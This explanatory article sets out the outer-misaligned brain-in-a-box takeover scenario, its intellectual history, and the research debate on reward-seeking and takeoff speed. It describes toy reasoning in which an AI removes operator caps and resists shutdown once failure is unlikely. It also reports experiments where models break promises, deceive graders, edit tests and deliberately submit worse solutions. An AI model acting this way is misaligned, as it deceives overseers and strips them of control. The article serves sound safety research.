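# Outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box: a fast AI takeover by one system trained on the wrong objective

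## What the scenario says and where it came from

An AI takeover scenario is a story about how artificial intelligence could come to control the future against human wishes. AI safety researchers write these stories to work out what would have to go wrong, and in what order. The outer-misaligned brain-in-a-box is among the oldest. In it, a single AI system seizes control very quickly, driven by the goal its makers trained it to pursue.

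In the scenario, an organisation trains a highly agentic system, one that has large-scale goals in the physical world and can carry out long plans on its own to reach them. During training, an objective function scores the system's behaviour, and the training process favours whatever scores well. The objective function might amount to "maximise production", which is easy to measure but leaves out most of what people want production for. The system adopts this goal as its own. It then becomes superintelligent, meaning better than humans at every task humans perform, so quickly that the world still looks much like the present one. During this period there is an intelligence explosion, a very rapid growth in capability that most versions of the scenario attribute to AI improving AI. After the explosion, nobody can reverse the takeover.

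Competition between companies and governments plays a limited role in this scenario. Competitive pressures, the incentives to develop or deploy dangerous systems so as not to fall behind, could explain why the organisation skimped on safety work before the catastrophe, particularly if it was in a race. They play no part once the system's rise begins, because it happens too quickly for anyone to reconsider whether to keep using the system.

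### How Clarke and Martin sort the takeover stories

This version of the story and its name come from *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical AI safety. Several writers had recently published takeover stories, and Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin said they had been confused for a while about how these related to one another and what each one assumed. They picked seven prominent stories and looked for the smallest set of questions that would tell them apart. They did not set out to defend this scenario or estimate its probability.

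They had some evidence that the confusion was widespread. Earlier that year, in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Seventy-five replied. The median answers for the five scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, but individual answers varied widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents put at least one scenario at 5% or below. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

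One of the five was the brain-in-a-box story, labelled "Superintelligence". The description that respondents read, which survives in part in a second copy of the survey post, began with a single AI system whose goals are hostile to humanity. Because it opened with the hostility of these goals rather than their origin, the answers are poor evidence about the outer-misaligned version in particular. In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for this scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett cautioned that people may have come to think some other catastrophe would happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible.

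For the 2021 post, Clarke and Martin define an AI takeover as a scenario in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. Martin repeated the definition in *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* (2021), which introduced the post and a companion piece on the scenarios' assumptions. The definition doesn't require violence or extinction, so it would include a world in which people live comfortably while AI systems with bad goals make all the important decisions. It would exclude a world controlled by AI systems with good goals. The definition doesn't specify whose standards apply when people disagree, though this hardly matters for a system that maximises production and nothing else.

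Three variables are enough to separate the seven stories. The first is speed, by which the authors mean whether AI capabilities jump over a very short period, much faster than one would predict by extrapolating past progress. A scenario is therefore fast if it breaks with the trend, however steep the trend is. One of the stories they class as slow, by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has AI progress running much faster than it did in 2021, but without a sudden jump. The brain-in-a-box scenario has such a jump, so it counts as fast.

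Takeover scenarios also differ in whether one system takes over (unipolar) or many do (multipolar). The brain-in-a-box scenario is unipolar almost by definition, because one system is far ahead before anyone else has anything comparable.

The last variable is alignment, or which undesirable goals the systems pursue and how they came to have them. Here Clarke and Martin rely on a distinction between outer and inner alignment. Researchers disagreed at the time about how to define the two terms, and the authors chose what they call roughly the "objective-focused approach":

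- **Outer alignment** is a property of the objective function. Such a function counts as outer aligned to the extent that it rewards, or leads to, the behaviour people actually want.
- **Inner alignment** is a property of the objective the system ends up with. That objective is inner aligned to the extent that it matches the objective function from training, or generalises correctly from it.

Because the definitions concern different things, a system can fail on one and pass on the other. The system in this scenario passes the inner test. It wants what its training rewarded, and its training rewarded the wrong thing. (In the inner-misaligned twin of the scenario, the system picks up some other goal along the way.)

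The words "to the extent that" matter because the paper treats outer alignment as a continuum. At the good end are objective functions that do very well at producing the wanted behaviour, such as a reward function, built with a technique called iterated amplification, that rewards a system to the extent that it tries to help its operators. At the other end are objectives that capture nothing people value, such as "maximise paperclips". "Maximise production" lies close to the paperclip end. Production has some connection to human welfare, but the paper calls it a crude measure in another of its stories and notes that it does not even aim at human approval. The paper also takes into account the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that it is unclear what a "safe" or "aligned" objective function would be. A continuum suits that doubt because one can say that one objective is worse than another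 without identifying a perfect one.

If outer misalignment comes in degrees, then probably every real objective function has some of it, so the label "outer-misaligned" does not by itself imply a catastrophe. The scenario must also assume that the objective is flawed enough to be disastrous once a superintelligent system acts on it.

Clarke and Martin list other variables that are useful for thinking about takeover, including the strength of competitive pressures and the point at which events become irreversible. Two of the variables, agency and generality, do not distinguish the stories. Agentic systems have large-scale objectives and can plan autonomously for the long term, and general systems are capable across the board rather than only in narrow domains. All seven stories feature highly agentic, generally capable systems, even those in which humans lose control gradually over years.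 Clarke and Martin would have welcomed more stories about agentic but narrow systems, which few people had written. They found takeover by non-agentic AI implausible because such systems are by definition worse than humans at making plans for the future. A reader who doubts that anyone will build general, agentic AI therefore has a reason to doubt all seven stories, not just this one.

### Where the "brain in a box" came from

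Clarke and Martin call this the "classic" scenario, the one most people remember from reading *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but they note that the book features many other scenarios. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had already conceded in a footnote that naming the scenario "Superintelligence" in their survey questions was probably a mistake, for the same reason. The link to Bostrom is therefore partly a claim about what readers remember, and it would be wrong to treat the scenario as a summary of the book.

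The phrase "brain in a box" is older, and appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book collects a long argument between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". They argued mostly in blog posts in late 2008 and debated live at Jane Street in June 2011. At the live debate, Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to visualise the future as "a brain in a box in a basement". People often credit him with the phrase, but he told the audience that someone else had come up with it and that he "stole it" because he loved it.

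He then described an AI programming team much like those of 2011. The team has some deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and builds an AI in its basement that is "smart enough to reprogram itself". An intelligence explosion follows. In his reply, Hanson restated the idea as something that starts very small and very quickly becomes very big, so that for a while the thing in the basement is outcompeting the rest of the world. Hanson thought there was a small chance of this and that some people should spend their time working on it. He disputed only that it was the most likely future.

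Hanson had described a similar image three years earlier. He opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself and stays closed until it can burst out and "take over the world" by undercutting nearly every industry. He then asked why anyone should find the AI version more reasonable than the business plan.

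The 2021 scenario no longer assumes the small basement project that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2011. In the remarks that a listener typed up as the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he expected the critical event to be a first working prototype running on a two-gigahertz processor, roughly the speed of the laptop he was holding up on stage. Clarke and Martin write only of "the organisation that trained the system", which could be a company of any size. The 2021 scenario also introduces training. Yudkowsky's team writes a program based on its insights, whereas the 2021 system is trained on an objective function. Without training, there would be no gap between the training objective and the learned goal, so the distinction between outer and inner misalignment would not apply.

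The basement passage also does not specify the AI's goals. Yudkowsky had views about those goals, but he treated them separately from the question of power. In a 2008 comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he objected when Hanson seemed to use "unfriendly" for any competitor that comes to dominate the others. Yudkowsky used the word to describe final values and behaviour, and he thought a single mind more powerful than every other could still be quite friendly. Clarke and Martin likewise list alignment and the number of systems as separate variables. The scenario's name needs "outer-misaligned" to specify what is wrong with the goal, because "brain-in-a-box" describes only how the AI gains power.

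In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, borrowed the phrase for a narrower claim. In his usage, a brain-in-a-box scenario is one in which the world goes abruptly from having only limited AI systems, which have not changed it very much, to having a machine with roughly the general abilities of a person. He treats whether the machine then improves itself to superhuman levels, and how fast, as a separate question.

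The 2021 scenario recombines Garfinkel's abrupt arrival with the later leap from human level to far beyond it. In Clarke and Martin's summary, one system quickly reaches superintelligence at everything humans do, which is the leap, and this happens "in a world broadly similar to today". That phrase more or less implies the abrupt arrival, because a world full of slightly less capable systems would not be broadly similar to the world of 2021. Yudkowsky had described both together, so in a way the scenario restores the older meaning, but the speed variable, which is meant to describe one sudden jump, now covers two.

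Either jump could happen without the other. A laboratory might suddenly produce a lone human-level system that then improves slowly, over years in which people could study it and competitors could catch up. That would fit Garfinkel's phrase but not the 2021 scenario. Or AI might approach human level gradually, through thousands of ordinary products, before one system pulls far ahead of the rest. Clarke and Martin discuss a case like this second one, Kokotajlo's story, and remark that its ending would look a lot like the brain-in-a-box scenario, except that the world would already be very different. An argument for a rapid intelligence explosion therefore does not show that it will begin in a world without advanced AI, and evidence that AI is arriving gradually does not rule out a sharp acceleration later.

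The older and fuller picture, in which the system could be built in a basement, is still in use. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a small team's system going from "unimpressive" to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little computing power. Byrnes reported that the vast majority of AI safety and alignment researchers now placed this scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified", and that his own view was much closer to the scenario than theirs was. This is one researcher's impression of the field, though it points in the same direction as the 69% in the 2021 survey. The scenario he describes also requires more to be true than the 2021 one, because a system that needed an enormous data centre would contradict it but could still fit Clarke and Martin's.

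The two authors warned at the top of the post that they might have miscategorised other people's scenarios, and they asked for corrections. According to a later note there, none had come, though one exchange in the comments comes close to a correction. The post ties a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to one slow scenario. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that Carlsmith's analysis applied to all of the scenarios. One of the authors largely agreed but still thought that the brain-in-a-box stories fell outside it. Carlsmith then agreed with Shah and said he had meant the analysis to cover basically all of these situations, with fast or slow takeoff and with outer or inner misalignment, provided that the systems end up seeking power and that this leads to catastrophe.

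## How a wrong objective becomes a dangerous goal

In this scenario, before the system has any unusual power, its makers leave something they value out of the objective function, and training then gives the system a goal that matches the objective. For almost any such goal, resources are useful and a shutdown is harmful, so the system has an unintended reason to take control. Such an omission is easy to make, but whether training produces a matching goal is much more contested. By 2026, researchers had begun to test parts of that question experimentally.

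### An illustration with 100 units

Suppose a community has 100 units of electricity and its people need 20 of them to live. A company trains a system to run its factories and rewards it for every unit used in production. If the system uses *x* units, its reward is *x* and people keep 100 − *x*, with no penalty if that is less than 20.

At first the operators control the supply of 100 units and cap production at 60. The system scores best by using all 60, which leaves people 40, twice what they need, so the objective looks fine. Later the system becomes able to remove the cap. The objective and the system's goal haven't changed, but it now gets its best score, 100, by using the whole supply, which leaves people none.

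A better objective would have led to the same behaviour under the cap. Suppose the company subtracts *w* points for each unit by which people fall short of 20. While production stays at 60, nobody falls short, so the penalty never applies. Without the cap, each unit beyond 80 earns one point and loses *w*. If *w* is above 1, the system stops at 80 and people keep their 20. If *w* is 0.9, the system takes everything, because that scores 82 rather than 80. An objective can therefore penalise unmet needs and still leave people with nothing. The operators could not tell from the capped system's behaviour whether their objective would protect people.

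The company never rewarded the system for removing caps. The cap matters only because it keeps the score at 60 when it could be 100. A shutdown would reduce all future scores to zero, so the system has a reason to prevent that too. The same would hold if it wanted to prove theorems or make paperclips with the electricity. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. Very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation.

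Clarke and Martin acknowledge in a footnote that some arbitrary objectives, and some training setups, would not encourage a system to seek influence, but they think many would. A system that wanted to use exactly 50 units would gain nothing by removing a cap of 60, though it might still resist a shutdown. The objective "maximise production" is dangerous because there is always more to produce.

A system with a reason to remove the cap may not try. Suppose that an attempt fails with probability *p*, and that after a failure the operators shut the system down for good. The attempt is worth 100(1 − *p*) on average and obedience is worth 60, so the system does better to obey whenever *p* is above 0.4. As the system becomes more capable, *p* falls, and when it drops below 0.4 the system stops obeying, even though its goal has not changed.

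### Understanding without caring

Bostrom's book also supplied the term "perverse instantiation", for when an AI satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. In one of his examples, a system with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. Making the system more intelligent would not solve this problem, because it could understand what the programmers meant and still pursue the goal they specified.

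The superintelligence probably understands very well what people want but does not care, because it ended up with a different goal. Clarke and Martin credit this point to Richard Ngo and consider it important and underappreciated. In the toy case, the system may know that people need 20 units, and this knowledge may even help it predict who will object, but the knowledge adds nothing to *x*.

Bostrom's view is compatible with Ngo's. He imagined a reader objecting that a superintelligence would surely know what its programmers had meant, and he replied that it might well know but would care about their meaning only instrumentally. His term describes what happens to the goal, while Ngo explains why greater intelligence doesn't prevent it. The difference between knowing and caring matters more now that language models can describe what people want, because that ability is not evidence that they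 have the same goals.

### The inner-misaligned twin

The inner-misaligned brain-in-a-box scenario has the same jump in capability and seizure of control, but the system's goal is not the one its makers trained it on. Clarke and Martin describe two ways this could happen. First, subgoals such as gaining influence or resources may repeatedly help systems score highly in training. Training may then favour systems that care about those subgoals in ways that eventually set them against people. In a roughly similar way, human evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about much else. Second, an influence-seeking system might arise by chance during training. It would score well because scoring well is a good way to gain influence, so training would not select against it.

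Researchers have observed harmless mismatches of this sort. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin. The agent instead learned to run rightward through the level, which had worked equally well in training. The example shows that a learned goal can differ from the rewarded one, but it doesn't show influence-seeking, which the agent had no use for.

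Clarke and Martin suspect that most people who find the brain-in-a-box plausible worry more about this inner-misaligned version. They cite only the example of Yudkowsky, who by their account was most concerned about an AI that learns to do something random. The outer-misaligned version assumes that the makers can reliably give a system the goal they score it on. Anyone who doubts that present methods allow that much control will expect a stranger goal than "maximise production".

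The two authors doubt that the difference would change the outcome. Either system would strongly seek influence and could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all opposition. What it did afterwards "probably wouldn't matter". They suggest one possible exception, which is that people can understand a goal like "maximise production", so early in the system's development they might be able to bargain with the system or blackmail it by threatening what it wants.

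The toy case shows roughly when a bargain could work. Suppose an attempt to remove the cap has a 30% chance of failing. The attempt is worth 70 to the system and obedience only 60, so it makes the attempt. If the operators permanently offer it 75 units, it does better to accept, and people keep 25. Since people need 20 units, the operators can offer at most 80, which is enough only while the chance of failure is above 20%. A rapid intelligence explosion would leave little time to make such a bargain, and the system would have less reason to keep its side as it grew stronger.

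The operators of an inner-misaligned system might not know what it wanted, and so might not know what to offer or threaten. But instrumental convergence weakens this contrast with outer misalignment, because a system with an obscure goal would probably still accept useful resources such as electricity.

### The dispute over whether systems want what they are trained on

The outer-misaligned version depends on the system adopting its training objective as its goal. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave a reason to doubt that this is the normal result, arguing that reward is not the optimisation target. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. The algorithm uses the score to make this adjustment, but the system itself need not represent the score, let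 alone want it.

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that picks up rubbish. Training might strengthen a computation like "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, grab it". A robot with many such computations would earn high reward for tidying up, but it would not necessarily care about reward, or about tidiness as a state of the world. On this view, a production system might learn thousands of useful factory habits without wanting to maximise anything.

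Turner's argument challenges two ideas of how a system's goal might match its training objective. In the first, which Clarke and Martin describe, the system aims for production. In the second, it aims for a high score. In the toy case, a system aiming for the score might remove the cap, leave the factories idle, and set the production counter to an enormous number. It would still have a reason to keep people away from the counter.

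The reply to Turner is that a sufficiently capable system could learn to pursue the score, because pursuing it works in almost every training task. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, set out an influential version of this argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Alex comes to understand how its training works. The people who evaluate it make systematic errors, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Training pushes Alex to exploit those cases while appearing safe, which Cotra called playing the training game.

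Cotra then explained how training on reward could lead to takeover. In her scenario, Magma deploys many copies of Alex, which transform science and technology so quickly that people lose their detailed understanding of events. If Alex wants reward, seizing control would let it keep its rewards high indefinitely. If it wants something else, control would give it security and resources. Penalising an early takeover attempt would probably make Alex more patient. Cotra deliberately simplified the story by assuming that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions against takeover, and she did not think it was the most likely path. Her argument also rests on reasoning about a hypothetical model.

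### Measuring reward-seeking

By 2026, researchers could test real models. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because a model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is to please the grader act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. The toy system posed the same difficulty under its cap.

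Their solution was to change the model's beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, including news articles and internal memos, and trained one copy of a model on a set in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If the model follows the grader, each copy should use the style it believes the grader prefers. The team gave leadership the opposite preference because, in early trials, models assumed that all the authorities wanted the same thing.

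The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It mostly identified the right authority, though the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of one RL run of OpenAI's o3 model. This run focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from the early checkpoint to the late one. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

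Another experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could finish only with that tool.

| What the documents told the model | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
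| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. The large change in the late model came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which nearly stopped it from breaking promises. With the other belief, it broke promises 87% of the time, which was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so.

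In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, the late model recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the grader will run tests, and decides to make the promise and break it. It writes, "This is explicit deception." This is a very small example of Ngo's point, since the model knows what its developers want and does something else.

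The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to cheat by editing tests.

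Models also cheat when nobody has trained them to. Højmark and colleagues cite the outside evaluator METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model on that test setup. They also cite an Anthropic report of a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases show models acting against the purpose of a task, but they are weaker evidence about motive, because a habit of exploiting tests can produce the same behaviour without any general concern for reward.

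The o3 result comes from a single training run, so it is uncertain how far it generalises. During an AI safety course, vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on automatically checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo may have had less of the relevant training, or the documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that they needed many revisions to get reliable results and that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. So far, the experiments support the claim that RL can produce reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

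### Why training might favour the score

The variety of training tasks may partly explain why a model learns to seek reward. A model trained on one kind of problem can score well with a few specific habits. Across thousands of kinds it would need thousands of habits, whereas "work out what scores well here" is one strategy that works for all of them. *Physics of RL* describes this with a mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for it to become dominant, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. If real training behaves like this, a general system like the one in this scenario would be more prone to reward-seeking than a narrow one. This is still a hypothesis from a toy model, however, and the exact goal is uncertain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that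 reward-seeking is a natural guess because it is simple and needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, but that several similar goals are plausible for the same reasons.

Training can also spread traits that contribute nothing to the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in small language models by giving each possible output a label for an arbitrary trait, basing reward on a separate hidden quality, and varying the correlation between the two. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively. The results closely followed the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which, in its simplest form, sets the change in a trait's average equal to the trait's covariance with relative fitness. If no output has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread.

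This gives a mechanism for the inner-misaligned twin, in which an arbitrary disposition comes along with good performance. But the experiment tracked labels on outputs, and a goal that shapes long-term plans is much more complicated. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others at Apollo Research, with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the more general problem. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several RL pipelines. The team argues that such measurements give researchers a shared basis for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that still dominate the subject, presumably including Turner's and Cotra's.

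### Outer or inner, and how large a goal

Under the 2021 definitions, grader-pleasing can be outer or inner misalignment, depending on the grader. If the grader gives more credit for a broken promise than for an honest admission of failure, the objective itself rewards the wrong behaviour, and a model that follows it is outer-misaligned. Half of the documents in the honesty experiment described this situation. If the grader rewarded honesty throughout training but the model learned to seek approval instead, the misalignment is inner, because the objective was sound and the model's goal did not generalise correctly. The trouble then begins only when the grader changes or disappears. A model that pleases the grader to protect some unrelated goal is also inner-misaligned, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish it from one that seeks approval for its own sake.

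The o3 results therefore only partly support the outer-misaligned scenario. They make it more believable that training can instil a goal close to what the developers score, rather than a random one. But the system in the scenario has production itself as its goal, whereas a grader-pleaser's goal is a favourable verdict on what it produces.

None of this shows that a model has world-scale goals. Most of the o3 measurements come from short, fairly simple programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a model might reason about graders when it codes and ignore them in conversation. A model that breaks a promise in order to pass a test may have no goal beyond passing it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) makes the general point that an AI can have a reward-seeking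 motivation without any coherent long-term goal. Cotra's argument that reward-seeking leads to takeover requires a system that aims for reward far into the future and will make plans to secure it.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that selfish, unambitious motives could develop into coordinated, long-term misalignment during deployment, for instance when copies of a system influence one another through shared context. Tests at the start of deployment would then be weak evidence of the system's later goals. The brain-in-a-box scenario leaves less time for such a change, unless it happens during the intelligence explosion itself.

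## How one system could leap ahead and seize control

A system with a bad goal does little damage while its operators can still overrule it. For the goal to lead to catastrophe in this scenario, a machine with roughly human abilities must arrive abruptly, become superintelligent soon afterwards, and then use its intelligence to take control of the world. The classic story treats these steps as one because they all happen within a short time, but each requires separate evidence. By December 2026, the abrupt arrival looked much less likely than a later leap in ability.

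### Abrupt arrival

Garfinkel objects to the idea that such a system would arrive suddenly. In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he contrasts the brain in a box with a smooth expansion of abilities, in which AI systems gradually take on more of the tasks that people do. People would meet the safety problems in mild forms first. A system that deceives its users clumsily is hard to sell, so its makers have a reason to fix the problem before anyone builds something more capable. The first very powerful system would also have to contend with many others that were only slightly weaker.

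Byrnes replied to this kind of argument in June 2025. He expects language models to stall and a different, now obscure kind of AI that learns more like the brain to overtake them. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm whose design fits into a small genome. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same unmodified design. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

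Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming graphics card could run such a system at human level and speed, and even train it from scratch. He expects the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. Before those first results, the new approach would be good only for toy demonstrations, so few people would be watching it.

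Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases, neither of which had attracted anything like the money that companies now spend on AI. Nuclear chain reactions, which he says are "arguably" another exception, are a closer match to AI. One reader also questioned his gaming card figure. Storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card. An efficient program might not need a byte per connection, so this doesn't refute Byrnes, but it shows how much his figure depends on disputed views about what the brain computes.

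Byrnes's premise about language models has held up poorly since 2025. He wrote that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which gives them a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. AI passed that ceiling in mathematics in 2026. That November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was found with AI. Byrnes had used the same problem to illustrate how an insight can stay hidden for a long time despite a million-dollar prize.

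Part of his position still holds. A mathematical problem is precisely stated and has a checkable answer, whereas his test of general intelligence was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Proofs are weak evidence that an AI could do this. In a July 2026 note, he still maintained that language models improve slowly, one improvement after another, because they depend on data and computing power, and that brain-like AI would not share this pattern.

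But the better language models become, the more likely they are to help discover any new approach. Byrnes considered this possibility and wasn't sure he cared, because his concern is what happens after the discovery. It matters a good deal for the 2021 scenario, because Clarke and Martin's system appears in a world much like that of 2021. By December 2026 more than a billion people used AI, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the leading laboratories' code. All this is compatible with Byrnes's version, since he expected cheap language models everywhere and ruled out only much greater upheavals, such as a four-year doubling of world output before superintelligence arrives. It fits the 2021 version less easily, because a sharp leap could still happen but would start in a world that already had a great deal of advanced AI.

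### The leap to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the speed of the leap as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, sets out his argument in *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom calls a takeoff from human level fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Optimization power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress with that effort. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system's own work drives most of its improvement. A more intelligent system can then apply more optimization power to itself, and this feedback loop is behind the intelligence explosion.

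The loop's speed depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system supplies all its own optimization power, so that this power equals its capability, *C*, which starts at 1. The rate constant is 1 per year.

| How recalcitrance behaves | Growth equation | Capability after *t* years | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 | *t* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to capability | d*C*/d*t* = 1 | 1 + *t* | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
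| Stays constant | d*C*/d*t* = *C* | e^*t* | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Falls in inverse proportion to capability | d*C*/d*t* = *C*² | 1/(1 − *t*) | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The system improves itself in every row. With rising recalcitrance, each gain makes further progress harder by exactly as much as it makes the system more able, so growth is linear. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Falling recalcitrance gives hyperbolic growth, which has no finite value at one year, so in practice some physical limit would have to stop it before then. Self-improvement by itself therefore doesn't imply an explosion. It would also be hard to tell early on which curve a system was following, because the three capabilities after six months are 1.5, 1.6 and 2, and nobody can measure intelligence very precisely.

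Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. A project might have everything ready except one last insight, it might buy much more hardware, or the system might read the whole internet and learn from it. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. Grace thought the case was weak. She argued that if extra hardware and reading are so useful, a project will probably have used them before reaching human level, and that they provide only a one-time boost in any case. Language models fit her expectation well, because developers trained them on enormous amounts of internet text long before the models could do research.

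She also thought Bostrom had shown only that effort would increase, a much weaker claim than that one project could contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, this saves 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast.

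Byrnes argues for a sharp takeoff without this feedback loop. He says people who expect language models to cause an intelligence explosion think further progress is difficult and getting harder, but that AIs doing research will multiply the available effort even faster. He thinks progress will be easy once the new approach works at all, so human researchers could do the rest without increasing their effort. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman after that takes very little. On his view, AI that is excellent at AI research would arrive only after the critical stage had passed. Evidence that self-improvement is slow would therefore not count against his argument, though the argument depends on an algorithm that nobody has found.

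### How much AI researchers could speed things up

For AI that develops out of present methods, the key quantity is the return on research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. The usual measure, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, better software also increases research effort, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1 and more time if it is below 1. In the table, constant recalcitrance corresponds to an *r* of 1 in the long run, and linear growth to an *r* of one half.

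The data do not settle which side of the threshold AI research is on. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above the threshold of 1, but the estimates are very uncertain and their range extends below it. Researchers also have only very imperfect measures of the inputs and outputs of software research.

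Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% probability that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at recent rates, which came from both better software and more computing power, but the explosion would have to match that progress through software alone. The estimates start from the point when AI can fully automate AI research. In December 2026, AI was doing a growing share of that research at the leading laboratories, but not all of it.

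Forethought's model allows for efficiency gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before software reaches its effective limits. The effective computing power used to train AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so these gains amount to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. At the lower end, a ten-year leap would be impossible however quickly the research went. Forethought illustrates how large the change could be by describing AI researchers who each think 120 times as fast as a person, and whose lead over the top human expert is about three times that expert's lead over a median one.

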